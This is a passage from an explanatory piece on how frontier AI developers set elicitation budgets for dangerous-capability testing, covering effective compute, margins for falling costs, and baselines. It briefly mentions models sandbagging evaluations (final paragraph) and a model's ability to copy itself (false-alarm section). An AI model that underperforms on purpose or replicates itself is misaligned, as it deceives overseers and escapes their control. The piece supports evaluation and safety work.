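The version in force since July 2026, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, sets no elicitation budget as a share of compute. Two of its thresholds instead describe who would use the model. One concerns help for individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The other concerns a well-resourced team that could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Such a team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. Models would reach a third threshold, for automated AI research, if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost.

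OpenAI also starts from the attacker, and its evaluations are supposed to approximate everything that an adversary could extract from a model. Evaluators use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They adjust the effort to the access people will have, and fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. OpenAI was revising its April 2025 framework in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the revision to a model called Astra, which had come close to a critical threshold for cybersecurity.

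Google tries to test the systems that others are likely to build with a model, so it adds scaffolding and extra computing time. It acknowledges that other people may put much more effort into eliciting a capability than it puts into assessing the risk. The exception is machine learning research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself. For that capability, it can also look at how much its models speed up its own work.

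| Policy | How it sets the budget | How it allows for later improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Less than 1 percent of training cost | A sixfold buffer, and new tests at least every three months |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | The resources of realistic attackers | Informal forecasts, and a new assessment after six months of better methods |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Described types of people and teams | A report on risks every three to six months |
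| OpenAI (2025) | The adversary in each threat scenario | Treats every result as a lower bound on capability |
| Google (2026) | Systems that others will probably build | Alert thresholds, which Google can adjust |

Outside the companies, the requirements are also general. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists as one element the intention to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate their full capabilities. Developers who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognize that they should assess and reduce risks continuously, before and after release. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they must also judge whether a risk is acceptable by sorting it into tiers with built-in safety margins. In a separate document published in May, OpenAI (2026)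 explains how its practices fit this code and a California law on advanced AI.

Setting a budget doesn't guarantee that evaluators will use it. In a review from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its tests had left out basic methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that this had hidden much, but neither method requires training, and almost any attacker could use them.

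The move from numbers to descriptions makes the budget harder to verify. Anyone could check whether Anthropic had spent 1 percent of the training cost, whereas "realistic attackers" leaves the company to decide how much effort is enough. But a precise number may not be useful if nobody can justify it. A compromise would be to describe the attacker and also publish how many hours, examples and dollars the evaluators used, so that outsiders could compare the two.

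### Converting improvements into compute

A better prompt, a fine-tuning run and a larger model can all raise the same score, and evaluators would like to compare them in one unit. One approach is to ask how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic called this unit Effective Compute. If S(C) is the score that a model reaches with training compute C, a method that raises a model trained with C₀ to the score s is worth a factor of

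K = S⁻¹(s) / C₀

where S⁻¹(s) is the compute that would normally be needed for that score. Suppose scores rise by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute, and a new prompting method adds 5 points. The method is then worth a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

The unit has two weaknesses as a common measure. First, the factor depends on the task, since a method that helps greatly with mathematics may do nothing for translation. Second, it measures how much a method improves performance but not the resources needed to use it. Anyone who has read a prompt can use it for free, even one that helps as much as a 3.2-fold increase in compute, so we also need the elicitation cost to know who can benefit.

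Anthropic used Effective Compute mainly for pretraining. It had no metric for the effect of improvements in prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning, so it counted them in months and reassessed a model once six months' worth had accumulated. The 2026 policy no longer schedules tests by Effective Compute and instead requires a risk report every three to six months, with additional analyses when a new model is significantly more capable than those already covered.

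### Why a budget needs a margin

An elicitation cost can fall after it is measured, even though the weights stay the same, because computing gets cheaper and researchers find better methods. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, which makes the measured cost an upper bound on the elicitation cost.

Suppose it costs $100,000 to bring out a dangerous behavior today, the attackers we worry about have $10,000, and the cost halves every year. It falls to $50,000 after one year, $25,000 after two and $12,500 after three. In general, a cost C₀ that halves every h years reaches a budget b after

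t = h · log₂(C₀ / b)

years, which is about 3.3 years in this case. A developer that plans to offer the model for two years has enough time, though not much to spare. Someone who publishes the weights has no such end date. At the same rate, even a behavior that costs $10 million to bring out today would cost less than $10,000 after ten years.

Costs may not fall this smoothly. If a new method published after one year cuts the cost from $50,000 to $10,000, the attackers can afford to elicit the behavior more than two years earlier. They may also never be able to afford it. Suppose $80,000 of the original cost is for compute and $20,000 pays experts to write demonstrations. If only the price of compute falls, the total will never drop below $20,000. A forecast therefore has to treat each resource separately.

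Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic designed its tests to raise an alarm at one sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger, and it repeated them after every fourfold increase. A model that just missed the alarm could therefore reach two thirds of the dangerous level before the next test, which left a safety margin of 1.5x. If the model was already in use, a prompting method equivalent to doubling its effective compute would have pushed it past the dangerous level. To catch such cases, Anthropic also planned tests every three months. If a released model proved more capable than the tests had indicated, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

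The sixfold margin proved hard to apply. In its review, Anthropic reported that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. Anthropic relied on rough estimates instead.

Redwood Research recommends forecasting how methods will improve and repeating the tests as they do, treating conditions as fixed between tests. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's secure servers, where the developer can respond to the results. Once the weights are published, later tests can only reveal a risk, so nearly all of the safety margin must be in place at release.

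### Budgets that are too generous

A larger elicitation budget is more cautious but not always better, because any model looks dangerous if the budget is large enough. Developers might then restrict or delay models that add no risk, and people might stop taking warnings seriously.

Anthropic has allowed for false alarms from the start. Under its 2023 policy, if a test raised an alarm, the company would pause training unless the stronger security measures for the next level were already in place. If analysis then showed that the test had been overly cautious, the company would design a new one and continue. A year later, Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself, at the level the company had originally tested for, did not justify the stronger safeguards, and made that ability a reason for further evaluation instead.

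Comparing a model with a baseline limits the problem. An attacker who can spend $1 million on elicitation could spend it on something else. If a hired specialist would do the same job for $500,000, an elicitation project that costs $700,000 adds nothing to the danger, even though the attacker can afford it. The largest budget worth testing is therefore

b = min(what the attacker can spend, with a margin; what the harm would cost without the model)

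Some kinds of harm are extremely expensive to cause without the model. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons concerns expertise so scarce that a team with millions of dollars may be unable to hire it. A large elicitation budget is reasonable for these harms because the attacker has no cheaper alternative.

OpenAI and Anthropic have used different baselines. For biological threats, OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline in 2023 was search engines and textbooks. For its current threshold on new weapons, it suggests comparing with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

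AI companies have also disagreed about whether to count other companies' current models. Anthropic's first policy ruled this out to avoid a "race to the bottom". Google and OpenAI consider other available models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic also does so in some cases under its 2026 policy, which then requires approval from its board and an independent trust.

The result can depend on the baseline. Suppose a harmful project costs $800,000 without AI, and three companies release models that lower this to $400,000, then $200,000, then $100,000. Each release only halves the previous cost, but the last model brings it to an eighth of what it was without AI. Evaluators can update the baseline with every release to test whether one more model makes things worse, or keep it fixed to measure how far the danger has grown.

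When the aim is to find out what a model might do by itself, the evaluator's budget should be large enough to overcome any sandbagging. But a long fine-tuning run on dangerous tasks may teach the model skills that it would never have shown in deployment. Giving a control model the same training can show whether this has happened.
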